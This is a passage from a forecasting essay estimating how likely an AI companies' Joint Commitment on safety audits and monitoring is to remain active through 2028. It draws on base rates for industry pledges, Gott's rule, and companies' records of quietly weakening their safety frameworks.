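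The forecast may also be hard to score, because companies don't always announce what they remove. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, documents the removal of a commitment to delete model weights. The accompanying announcement said that hard unilateral commitments as a class were being removed, but it didn't mention that one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It adds that a company's internal practice can stay the same or improve while its public document gets weaker, which is fair, though outsiders can't rely on practice they can't see.

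The Joint Commitment counts as "active" here if the companies or the government are visibly carrying it out. It had no dates at first but now has some. By 31 December 2026 each company is due to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

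The pledge also has officials assigned to it, which the Seoul commitments never had. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders have warned companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new rules at their first official meeting, as *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports.

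The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are the closest precedent. They went dormant when the administration that had secured them left office 18 months later. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the Joint Commitment shouldn't go dormant for the same reason before the forecast ends. That is a good reason to forecast a figure well above Gott's 8 percent.

There are two reasons not to make the estimate much higher. First, officials leave and attention shifts, and a one-page pledge without penalties gives nobody a strong reason to keep checking it. Second, the pledge could end for a better reason, if Congress made its audits compulsory. Such a law has perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of taking over the pledge's central duties by the end of 2028.

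If all six companies name their auditors and hold their board reviews by early 2027, the chance that the pledge is still active at the end of 2028 rises to perhaps 55 to 75 percent. If two or more miss the deadlines without explanation and the government doesn't object, it falls to 20 to 40 percent.

### Does AI move too fast for old cases to apply?

Someone could object that these comparisons are all with industries that change slowly. The distillers faced much the same decision in 1956 as in 1955, but an AI company may face a completely different one within a year. On this view, a hazard of 7 percent a year in chemicals and banking is no evidence about AI commitments.

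The objection doesn't apply to Gott's rule, because the rule contains no unit of time. It gives a pledge that has lasted two generations of models an even chance of lasting two more, however quickly those arrive. The base rates are measured in calendar years, but we can adjust them. If commitments end at a rate of 7 percent a year, each has an 86 percent chance of surviving until the end of 2028. If AI companies go through three years' worth of change in every calendar year, that chance falls substantially, to 65 percent, but survival is still more likely than not.

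The objection is strongest for particular duties. The formula that gives the Joint Commitment a 95 percent chance of reaching one year would, if applied in September 2024, have given Anthropic's pause pledge a 91 percent chance of outlasting the date when the company dropped it. One miss proves little, but three of the four AI frameworks weakened within two and a half years even on the stricter count, whereas four-fifths of the older commitments were intact after two years. Central duties seem to weaken faster in AI, so the forecast for the strongest duty relies mainly on the AI companies' own record, even though that record is small.

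Other causes of failure, such as elections, legislation and court rulings, have not sped up with the technology. The United States holds elections every two years, and the banks' climate alliance lost its American members within weeks of one. A pledge whose survival depends mostly on who holds office, as the Joint Commitment's probably does, should last about as long as similar pledges in other industries.

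Fast AI progress mainly shortens the time before a promise becomes burdensome to keep. Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default had a similar effect on advertisers who had promised to honour it.
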